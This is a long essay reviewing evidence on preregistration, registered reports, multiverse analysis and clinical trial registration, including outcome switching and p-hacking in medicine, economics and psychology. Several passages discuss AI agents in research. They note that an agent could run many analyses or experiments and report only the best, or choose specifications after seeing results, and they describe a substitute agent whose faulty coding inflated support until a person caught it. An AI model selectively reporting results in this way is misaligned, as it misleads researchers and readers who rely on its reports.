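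Rubin's other objection is harder to answer. If researchers may change the analysis after seeing the sample, nobody knows how often they would do so across other samples, so the false positive rate is unknown again. Defenders of preregistration, who call it "a plan, not a prison", allow such changes for good reasons. Lakens replies that some changes make a conclusion more valid, for example when the data violate the planned test's assumptions. Reporting the planned result alongside the changed one shows readers what difference the change made, but it doesn't restore a known error rate if the planned test was unsuitable.

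### Exploratory and iterative work

Model building is hard to preregister. A psychologist modelling how memories fade might fit an equation, see where it fails, revise it and try again. Each version depends on how the last one failed, so nobody could list them all beforehand. At a conference described in *Don't Interfere with my Art*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin argued against preregistering such work. The post itself argues that a plan serves transparency and need not restrict the modeller. Navarro, a co-author of both critiques above, likes the idea of preregistration but observes in *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* that people use it for the three different goals in the title. A modeller can keep a transparent record of every version without specifying any in advance.

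Treating plans as a gold standard could even discourage good habits. *You must tug that thread*, a post on the Psychonomic Society's website, describes hypothetical researchers who register the same standard test every time, and whatever checks their software runs by default. The plan stops them from trying several transformations of the data to reach significance, but it gives them no reason to run the further checks that a sceptical scientist would think of only after seeing something odd.

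Experimental biologists have similar complaints. Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, say that preregistration can make research more credible but remains uncommon in the life sciences, and ask whether the format could suit researchers better. *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research* (2026) points to "omics" studies, which measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. These studies are meant to find outcomes worth studying, so choosing outcomes after seeing the data is a legitimate part of the method. *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (2026) proposes separate templates for exploratory and confirmatory laboratory studies. With an exploratory template, researchers could record what they will measure without having to invent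 a hypothesis.

Preregistration may be less of a burden than people fear. *A survey of researchers' attitudes to preregistration in animal research* (2026) found that researchers who had never preregistered expected more problems than others reported after doing it, and some wrongly believed they could not depart from a plan. However, those who chose to preregister may have had fewer problems partly because their projects suited it.

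Registered reports require an extra round of review, which slows publication. This is often an obstacle in AI research because the field relies on annual conferences. Registered reports also don't suit theoretical work or the search for hypotheses. Gundersen's column for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the top 20 AI journals offered them, though its most recent reference is from 2019. Despite the title, Gundersen concluded that there was no case against registered reports in general and that AI journals should offer them.

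### Plans that allow for change

Some adapted forms of preregistration leave room for discovery. A conditional plan, like Vaccaro's template, allows changes that follow a rule set in advance. For a restaurant survey, the plan might include the rule "If a restaurant closed between the two surveys, count its employment as zero." Researchers can check a complicated plan by running all its branches on thousands of simulated datasets that contain no real effect and counting the false positives. An agent can do this with little effort, but the plan still covers only the problems that someone foresaw.

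In staged registration, researchers disclose how much they already knew when they registered their plan. In *Preregistration as a guide to reproducibility and scientific competence*, Benning (2016) distinguished preregistration, done before data collection, from coregistration, done after collection starts but before analysis, and postregistration, done after analysis begins. Under these definitions, a new plan for Card and Krueger's survey could be a coregistration at best. Researchers can also add dated amendments, explaining each departure from the plan and stating whether they had seen the results.

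The adaptation with the best statistical support is to explore one part of the data and then write a plan for the rest. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses new data. Its system, Brain Researcher, has AI agents analyse brain-imaging data within limits that a researcher sets. One project studied TRIBE, an AI model that predicts, among other things, how the brain responds to sounds. The agent compared many pairs of sound categories and found that TRIBE's later layers represented speech and tools as more alike than its early layers did. The researcher fixed this prediction and the analysis before testing the prediction on three new sets of 48 sounds. The pattern appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also appeared in three of four collections of sounds that the project had not used before, but that test was inconclusive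 (adjusted p = 0.396).

A second project shows why the new data matter. The agent proposed 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from brain connections, and the best reached a correlation of 0.487 with the actual scores. The researcher then froze a related method, which reached a median correlation of 0.332 in further tests, compared with 0.235 for a published method. These tests only split the same group of people in new ways, so they could not show that the advantage would hold in other people.

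### Reporting every defensible specification

Even if every study followed its preregistered plan, the published results could still conflict. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, points out that journals reward novelty and that many results depend on small analysis choices. Researchers could therefore register whichever design seems likely to contradict earlier papers, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking.

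Multiverse analysis means running every defensible specification and reporting all the results. The number of specifications is the product of the number of options at each step, so four choices with five options each make 625.

Chen and colleagues used Brain Researcher to examine the claim that people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between broad brain networks than in the connections within them. The scans came from 182 patients and 181 other people. Of the 480 specifications in the full multiverse, 24 were distinct for this claim, and 12 of those supported it. The claim held in every specification that used either of two ordinary correlation measures, and in none that used partial correlation, which removes associations shared with other brain regions, or mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships. A paper that used only one specification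 could therefore have reported either answer.

The multiverse analysis can't show which measure is right, or even whether the measures address the same question. The share of favourable results also isn't the probability that the claim is true. If the analyst had added 12 more specifications based on ordinary correlations, and all had supported the claim, the share would have risen from 50% to 67% with no new evidence. Someone still has to decide which specifications are defensible, and an agent could make that decision after seeing the results.

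An error can also go unnoticed when every specification shares it. After a server fault, a substitute agent in the schizophrenia project counted any significant difference as support, even one in the wrong direction, so support for the claim looked nearly universal. Brain Researcher's automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results. Chen and colleagues then added a check for direction, which should catch this particular error.

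### Attempts at refutation and new experiments

Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of existing data usually adds plausible explanations without ruling any out. An agent writing software can run each program and discard those that fail, they say, but an agent analysing a health survey has no similar way to check its explanations against the world. Their opposing vitamin D analyses illustrate this problem. They therefore want readers to treat agents' findings from existing data as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

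In the meantime, they propose that every claim come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to break its conclusion. Journals would require code that runs, and reviewers would have their own agents attack the main claim. Researchers used to excuse skipping such checks by saying they took too long, but agents can run them in little more time than the original analysis takes.

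Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of tests a hypothesis could fail. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The product of valid e-values from successive tests also averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so it reaches 20 by chance at most 5% of the time. In one comparison, POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. However, it has worked only with existing databases, and no formula for combining tests can correct a bias the tests share.

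The argument somewhat understates the value of reanalysis, which can also rule out explanations. Brain Researcher's multiverse analysis showed that the schizophrenia claim depended on the connectivity measure, and Meta's agent traced an odd metric to double counting. Hostile review is also biased, as Balani and Panda found when they told a model to criticise harshly, so attempts at refutation need a standard for what counts as success. But Fa and Culjak are right that reanalysis cannot separate two explanations that predict the same data.

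### Errors that survive all three safeguards

Suppose researchers register a perfect plan to test whether people with more vitamin D are less depressed, seal half the data and log every analysis. They find a strong association, and it holds in the sealed half. The association could still arise because spending time outdoors raises vitamin D and also improves mood in other ways. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both things under study.

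Poor measurement can survive in the same way. In a simple regression, random error in the measured cause shrinks the estimated effect towards zero:

expected estimate = true effect × V / (V + E),

where V is the true variance of the cause and E is the variance of the measurement error. If the two are equal, the estimate is half the true effect. Devezer and colleagues give a simulated example with a true effect of 20, where an analysis that ignored measurement error gave a 95% interval of 7.9 to 12.4. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With enough measurement error, studies can almost perfectly reproduce a finding of no effect when the real effect is large.

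| Error | Why it survives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | The hidden factor affects the explored and sealed data alike | An experiment that assigns the supposed cause at random |
| Poor measurement | Every analysis uses the same flawed measure | A second instrument, or cases with known values |
| Unrepresentative sample | A random holdout lacks the same people | Data from another population |
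| Faulty code | The registered code makes the same mistake on the sealed data | Simulated data with a known answer, or an independent rewrite |
| Theory that fits any result | Every outcome counts as support | A test where a rival theory predicts something different |

A log can help reviewers find faulty code, but only if they check it. Most of the other remedies need new data. Researchers could collect new data on vitamin D, for example, by randomly assigning supplements, but they can't do this for historical studies like Card and Krueger's.

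New experiments would need their own safeguards. Fa and Culjak expect agents to gain control of automated laboratories, where they could design and run experiments. An agent could then run hundreds of experiments and report only the best one, just as it can with analyses of a single dataset.

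## Whether trial registration changed what trials report

Clinical trials are the longest-running test of compulsory registration. When researchers register a trial, they name its primary outcome (the main measure for judging the treatment) and usually some secondary outcomes. Trial results became less favourable to new treatments after registration became compulsory, but in about a third of papers the primary outcome still differs from the registered one.

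### How registration became compulsory

In the 1990s and 2000s, evidence that sponsors were withholding unfavourable results led to calls for a public record of every trial. The US government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of many leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began in or after July 2005.

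A US law followed in 2007. It requires the sponsors of many trials to register them within 21 days of the start and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on a primary outcome (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023, *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*). Sponsors had to comply with the reporting rules by April 2017.

Neither the journals nor the law required a full analysis plan, and researchers can edit their entries at any time. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version but displays the latest, so readers have to look for the original.

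### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before their results were published, and none of the earlier ones were.

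Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose. Some of these benefits may have been real. But even if the treatments did nothing, one test in forty would wrongly favour the treatment. If each trial tested 26 independent outcomes, nearly half the trials would then find at least one benefit by chance.

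The difference between the two periods is too large to dismiss as chance (p = 0.0005), even with so few trials, but its cause is much less clear. Registration and publication date coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible.

Kaplan and Irvin rule out some alternative explanations fairly convincingly. The later treatments were not tested against stronger comparators, since 64% of the later trials compared the treatment with a placebo, versus 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies helped fund or supply nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.

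Other explanations are still plausible. Routine care for heart disease had improved, so new treatments had less room to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this may have contributed. At least eight of the later trials also tested hormones, vitamins or fish oil, while the earlier successes included beta blockers and clot-dissolving drugs. Kaplan and Irvin reply that regulators had already approved the later treatments, but approval for another use does not show that a treatment prevents heart attacks.

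A change in what the trials measured also explains part of the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But the success rate fell even among trials that mainly counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, from roughly 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

The funding dates also weaken the case that registration was the cause. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration may have discouraged the researchers on those trials from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results, but it came too late to shape their original plans. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

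### Null results in anaesthesia research

Registration might also make it harder to leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Chong, Imberger and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research*, tested this with about 2,100 randomised trials presented at the American Society of Anesthesiologists' annual meetings. They checked which trials later appeared in a journal, before and after the editors' rule took effect.

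| Meetings | Positive trials later published | Null trials later published | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 58% | 41% | 2.01 |
| 2010–2016 | 53% | 47% | 1.28 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of publication for positive and null trials, so a value of 1 would mean no bias. The ratio fell by 37% (95% interval 7% to 57%), a substantial but rather uncertain improvement.

However, the share of trials presented at the meetings that were positive hardly changed, from about 73% in the first period to 72% in the second. If registration had stopped many researchers from picking favourable outcomes, this share should have fallen, as it did in the heart trials. Registration may therefore have done more to get null results published than to change what researchers found.

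This study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes in publishing. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' registration requirement had reduced publication bias.

### Drug companies and their own products

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) looks for bias from financial motives by comparing antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Oostrom attributes most of this difference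 to publication bias, meaning that manufacturers were less likely to publish trials in which their drug did poorly.

The sponsor's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It nearly disappeared in preregistered trials, although the difference between these and other trials was significant only at the 10% level. The advantage declined gradually and kept declining after the 2007 law, so Oostrom can't fully separate the effect of registration from those of the new reporting rules and changing attitudes to openness. This evidence is still stronger than the evidence from the heart trials, because it compares the same drugs.

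Another approach is to look for a cluster of p-values slightly below 0.05, which widespread p-hacking would probably leave. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, found no such cluster among primary outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, although earlier studies had found such clusters in journals. The difference may be partly because journals prefer significant results, whereas the registry accepts any result.

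In trials sponsored by drug companies, 46% of results were significant in phase II, where researchers usually test a drug on a small group, but 71% were in phase III, the larger trials on which regulators mainly rely. Companies may have hidden failures, or they may have dropped unpromising drugs after phase II. Adda and colleagues linked the phases to estimate how much of the increase dropping drugs could explain. For the ten largest companies, it explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point increase, and the remainder was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, part of the increase remained unexplained. The number of their phase III results also jumped at the significance threshold, which suggests that some companies had left out results that fell short.

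These trials were all in the registry, so the comparison can't show what registration itself achieved. Decker and Ottaviani came closer to measuring that by comparing trials registered no later than their start date with trials registered afterward. Among the late registrations, primary-outcome results were about 54% more common just inside the threshold for statistical significance than just outside it. Trials registered on time showed no clear jump. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor and accounted for safeguards such as blinding. It came mainly from trials with long registration delays, which fits the idea that late registration gives researchers time to see results first.

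The sample probably makes trials in the registry look better than they are. Only 9.5% of the eligible drug trials reported an exact p-value for a primary outcome, and these tended to be larger and better designed than the rest. A smooth distribution of p-values also can't rule out outcome switching, since a researcher may replace a failed outcome with one that easily passes the significance threshold.

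### How often the primary outcome changes

Outcome switching means changing which outcome counts as primary between a trial's registration and its publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a systematic review from 2023, gives the example of a trial of a brain procedure for tremor. The researchers registered complications as the primary outcome and improvement in tremor as a secondary one, but in the paper the primary outcome was improvement in hand tremor after three months.

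Reviewers who compare registrations with papers usually also count it as a discrepancy when a primary outcome is dropped, added or measured at a different time than registered. Four studies found fairly similar rates of discrepancies. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 earlier comparisons, and *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) covered 89. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, sampled trials from all areas of medicine. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, examined trials in 12 journals on digestive and liver disease.

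| Source | Evidence | Trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 27 earlier studies | Median of 31% |
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* | 6,314 studies in 70 articles | 29% to 37% (95% interval for the average) |
| Chen and colleagues | 389 trials published 2011–2015 | 33.4% (130 trials) |
| Shang and colleagues | 285 trials published 2017–2021 | 26.7% (76 trials) |

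The first three figures are not independent, because the 2023 review includes the 2019 study and most of the studies that Jones and colleagues used. The rates behind the averages also vary widely. The 2023 review estimates that another similar study could find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

Estimates of how often trials report outcomes selectively depend heavily on what counts as a change. The highest recent figure in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) comes from a study of stroke trials that considered every outcome and found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials. The lowest comes from a review that judged only 6 of 600 sampled trials to be at high risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome. However, the reviewers could find a registration or protocol for only 123 of the 600, so they could not check the rest.

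A vague registration can also hide a switched outcome. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial in which the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89 across eight definitions of bleeding. If the researchers had registered only "bleeding", any of the eight definitions would have matched the registration.

### Disclosed changes and favourable ones

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, such as a measuring device that proves unreliable, but they rarely tell readers. The 2023 review estimates that 4% to 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclosed any change.

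The same review found that 49% to 66% of the changes it could assess favoured statistically significant results, for example by dropping an outcome that was not significant. Jones and colleagues found a median of 50%, and thought this was probably an underestimate because the papers often gave too little information to tell. If these averages are right and the rates are unrelated, about one trial in six has an undisclosed change that favours significance. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of trials and some also cover secondary outcomes.

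Switching may also exaggerate how well treatments work. Chen and colleagues found that trials with a changed primary outcome reported effects 16% larger on average than other trials (95% interval 4% to 27%). But the difference shrank to 4%, and was no longer significant, when they left out trials that compared more than two groups. In the 2023 review, trials with discrepancies were no more likely than others to report a significant result. So the evidence that switching is common is much stronger than the evidence about how much it distorts results.

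### Comparing the record and acting on it

A registry exposes a switched outcome only if someone compares the registration with the paper. The COMPare project, based at the University of Oxford, did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, starting in October 2015. It found 354 planned outcomes that the papers left out and 357 new ones that the papers did not identify as new, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. Both totals include primary and secondary outcomes.

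The *COMPare* project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials it judged misreported. All five journals had already endorsed reporting guidelines that call for authors to disclose such changes. None of the other 88 articles in the 2023 review had tried to correct the papers they criticised.

Giving reviewers the registration may not be enough. In a trial mentioned in the 2023 review, researchers sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Another project assigned one reviewer to look for discrepancies, but tested only whether this was practical. In the registry that Bisht and colleagues propose for AI-generated hypotheses, entries would be structured, so software could compare them with the published claims. A journal or funder would still have to act on any mismatch.

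Journals do not always enforce the registration rule. Shang and colleagues found that 41 of 282 trials in journals that required registration were unregistered. Across all 362 trials in their sample, including those in journals without the rule, 69% were registered in advance. Chen and colleagues found that 92 of 559 trials were registered only after the study was complete, when the researchers could already have known the results. Advance registration is less common in some fields. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 23% of 361 trials of exercise for chronic low back pain were registered in advance.

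Enforcement of the US law has also been weak. By February 2023, only 43.5% of the completed or terminated drug trials that Decker and Ottaviani examined had posted any results, although the law did not apply to all of them. Sponsors who break the reporting rules can face fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not issue its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021, about 14 years after Congress passed the law. By April 2023, the FDA had issued four notices and collected no fines.

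## Whether preregistration reduced p-hacking in psychology and economics

Preregistration has mostly been voluntary in psychology and economics, so researchers who preregister may differ from those who don't. In economics, experiments with a detailed analysis plan show fewer signs of p-hacking than experiments with only a registration. In psychology, registered reports have far fewer positive results than ordinary papers, but the one comparison limited to ordinary preregistration found no such difference.

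### How p-hacking shows up in published results

To compare results from many papers, researchers convert each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. Nothing about the economy makes 1.96 special, so across thousands of results, the number at each value should change smoothly around it. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, there will be too few results just below 1.96 and too many just above it. A caliper test compares the number of results in two narrow bands, such as 1.76 to 1.96 and 1.96 to 2.16.

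Jerke, Velicu and colleagues (2025), in *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959*, looked for bunching in 12,340 test statistics from one leading economics journal. They found bunching at the 10% significance level even in the early decades, when computing was slow and expensive. It later moved to the 5% level.

Bunching of test statistics just above the significance threshold is an imperfect sign of p-hacking. Journals that reject non-significant results produce the same pattern even if every author is honest. Rounding can also produce bunching, since a published effect of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, whatever the unrounded value was.

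Caliper tests also miss p-hacking that produces results well past the significance threshold. An analyst who stops at the first significant result will often get a z-statistic just above 1.96. But the best of 100 independent tests where no effect exists typically has a z-statistic of about 2.7, which is outside even a fairly wide band around 1.96. Caliper tests would therefore probably miss much of the searching that AI agents do.

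### Registration and detailed plans in economics

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The American Economic Association's registry lets researchers register a trial without a pre-analysis plan, so it is possible to compare the effects of registration alone with those of registration and a plan together. Researchers had preregistered the trials in 83 of the articles, and 44 of these also had a plan.

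Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results close to the 5% threshold, those from preregistered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely in the others.

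A trial counted as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, which may be too generous. Requiring registration before the trial began left only 29 articles, but their results still bunched above the significance threshold.

Pre-analysis plans seemed to reduce p-hacking. Among preregistered trials, results near the 5% threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one. At the 10% threshold, however, a plan made no difference to the share of results that were just significant.

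This is weaker evidence for plans than it appears. Trials with a registration but no plan had a higher publication ratio than trials with no preregistration, so part of the gap may come from something unusual about those 39 articles. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with unregistered trials, the difference near the threshold was not significant. They decided to study the effect of plans only after colleagues suggested it. They call their whole study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted their own plan before starting the analysis.

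Randomised trials in economics also had fairly little bias to remove. Brodeur and colleagues cite a publication ratio of 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects from non-experimental data. Plans might reduce bias more in these studies, but researchers rarely write plans for them.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that making plans compulsory might not have the same effect, since researchers who plan willingly may already be more careful. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, but only 35% of the test statistics from trials in those journals came from preregistered articles.

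### How precise the plans are

A bare registration may do little partly because its wording can be vague, such as "health outcomes" instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest". Brodeur and colleagues found that about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles used outcomes missing from the registration. In eight articles, none of the main estimates used a registered outcome.

Pre-analysis plans are better but often incomplete. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans that political scientists and economists registered between 2011 and 2016. They considered a variable clear if two programmers, given only the plan, would construct it the same way without asking questions.

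| What the plan made clear | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| The main hypotheses | 90% |
| The main outcome | 77% |
| The exact statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data or dropouts | 25% |
| What to do about outliers | 8% |

Just over half of the plans clearly stated the hypothesis, treatment, outcome and model. But even a clear plan can allow selective reporting if it lists too many hypotheses, and 8% listed more than 50. Only 29% of the plans with more than five hypotheses included a commitment to adjust for the number of tests.

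Ofosu and Posner could compare 93 of the plans with a resulting paper. In 61% of cases, the paper or its appendices reported every primary hypothesis in the plan. New hypotheses appeared in 18% of the papers, and 82% of those didn't say the hypotheses were new. The statistical model differed from the plan in 14 papers, and only one of them mentioned the change.

Ofosu and Posner still view preregistration favorably, because even an incomplete plan rules out some choices. In a survey of 155 researchers, about eight in ten also said writing a plan had led them to improve their design or analysis, although a quarter typically spent more than a month on one. Checking was less common, and only 39% said a journal reviewer had ever mentioned their plan.

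### Conflicting results in psychology

The largest difference in psychology comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers, and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

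The 96% is too high to be the real success rate. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would succeed only 80% of the time. *Positive result rates in psychology* notes that psychology studies are notorious for their low chance of detecting effects.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports and found almost no difference. They took 193 preregistered studies that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering, and matched each with an unregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. They expected preregistration to reduce both the number of positive results and the size of effects. Instead, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and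 0.36 in the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. More of them also included a power analysis (55% compared with 23%), which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect.

Other comparisons fall between these two. Schäfer and Schwarz mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, as did Toth and colleagues. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period.

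| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Registered reports | 46% | 78% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |

The share of positive results in ordinary papers ranges from 66% to 96%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, which is usually the one the authors most want to support, and counted partial support as positive. van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, but only the first result for each registered hypothesis in the preregistered ones. If secondary results are less often significant, this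 difference in counting would make the unregistered papers look less biased than they were.

The result is also imprecise. Converted to percentages, the 99% interval for the positive rate among preregistered studies runs from roughly 55% to 79%. The rate for the other studies was 68%, so a moderate benefit from preregistration is still possible.

In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) describes having cited this study to ask whether psychology should abandon the preregistration movement. After reading the evidence that defenders sent, Conway accepted that preregistration could be valuable in a small role. The study supports doubts about how much ordinary preregistration achieves, but is too imprecise to show that preregistration achieves nothing.

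### Why registered reports may differ from ordinary preregistration

The most important difference between registered reports and ordinary preregistration is probably that registered reports are guaranteed publication. Suppose psychologists run 100 studies without any p-hacking, and 44 give positive results. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the other 56, about 96% of the published studies will be positive. Ordinary preregistration can't prevent this, because a preregistered study with a disappointing result may still go unpublished. We therefore can't tell from the gap that Scheel and colleagues found how much p-hacking registered reports prevented. Similarly, preregistration could have reduced p-hacking in the studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined, even though most of the published results were positive.

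Registered reports also leave authors less freedom than ordinary preregistrations, which usually go unreviewed. Reviewers can find gaps in the plan before authors can exploit them, and *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval.

Researchers may also use registered reports for different kinds of studies than they publish as standard papers. A guarantee of publication is most valuable to someone testing a risky hypothesis or repeating a disputed experiment, where a negative result is likely. Registered reports would then have fewer positive results even if the format did nothing to prevent bias. Careful researchers may also be more likely to choose the format.

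In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers on similar topics, and no less novel or creative. Here too, the format may have improved the studies, or better researchers may have chosen it.

### An early experiment in parapsychology

Parapsychologists tried something close to registered reports decades before mainstream psychology did. In 1974, Martin Johnson, a professor at Utrecht, proposed that researchers submit a paper without its results and begin the study only after an editor had promised to publish it. Johnson and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published both such studies and ordinary papers from 1976 to 1993.

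Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared papers accepted before their results were known with ordinary papers, judging each paper without knowing which group it belonged to. Significant results supported 8.4% of the 131 hypotheses in the papers accepted early and 28.4% of the 232 in the ordinary papers.

Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think psychic abilities don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of sound tests should be significant by chance. The 8.4% for preregistered studies is compatible with this (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the 28.4% for the other studies is far too high. However, researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The journal also doesn't seem to have kept the original plans, so nobody can check whether researchers followed them.

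Results from a more recent parapsychology registry suggest that reviewing plans may help even without guaranteed publication. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines the registry that the University of Edinburgh has run since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and request changes to nearly all. Significant results supported 16% of the registered hypotheses, compared with 46.6% of hypotheses in unregistered papers from the same journals and period. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce bias only if someone scrutinises the plans.

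Scrutiny may well matter, but the comparison somewhat favours the registry, which Watt helped to found. The registered group included results that researchers had posted only on the registry, while all the unregistered results came from published papers. Publication bias could explain part of the gap. The 16% is also well above the 5% expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt say that participants may have picked up clues through their ordinary senses or that the randomisation may have been poor, and a preregistered plan would not prevent either problem.

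### Departures from psychologists' plans

Psychologists often depart from their preregistered plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined papers that received a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the papers' 38 plans, 11 were unusable because Claesen's team could not identify the final version or the plan lacked basic details.

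Of the 27 studies that could be checked, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that wasn't fully disclosed. These departures involved the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the rules for excluding data in 12 and the sample size in five.

Claesen and colleagues found discrepancies in 24 of the 27 studies, but this doesn't show how many were p-hacked, because they counted any clear discrepancy, however small, and did not test whether it had favoured the hypothesis. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. Changes to exclusions and analyses are more worrying, because Simmons and colleagues showed that such choices can greatly increase false positives. About a third of clinical trial papers have a discrepancy in the primary outcome alone.

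van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own plan openly. They had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but later decided that leaving them out would make the comparison fairer. They explained the change and gave the result both ways, with p = 0.96 for the new analysis and p = 0.98 for the planned one.

### A retracted paper on high replicability

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published what seemed to be strong evidence for these reforms. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues) reported a high replication rate for new findings and said that this justified confidence in "rigor enhancing methods". Brian Nosek, a preregistration advocate, co-authored the paper. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented the six-year project as evidence that research on complex social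 behaviour could be highly rigorous.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the paper stated that they had. It also says they chose outcomes and analyses after seeing the data, misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and reported the data and analyses incompletely.

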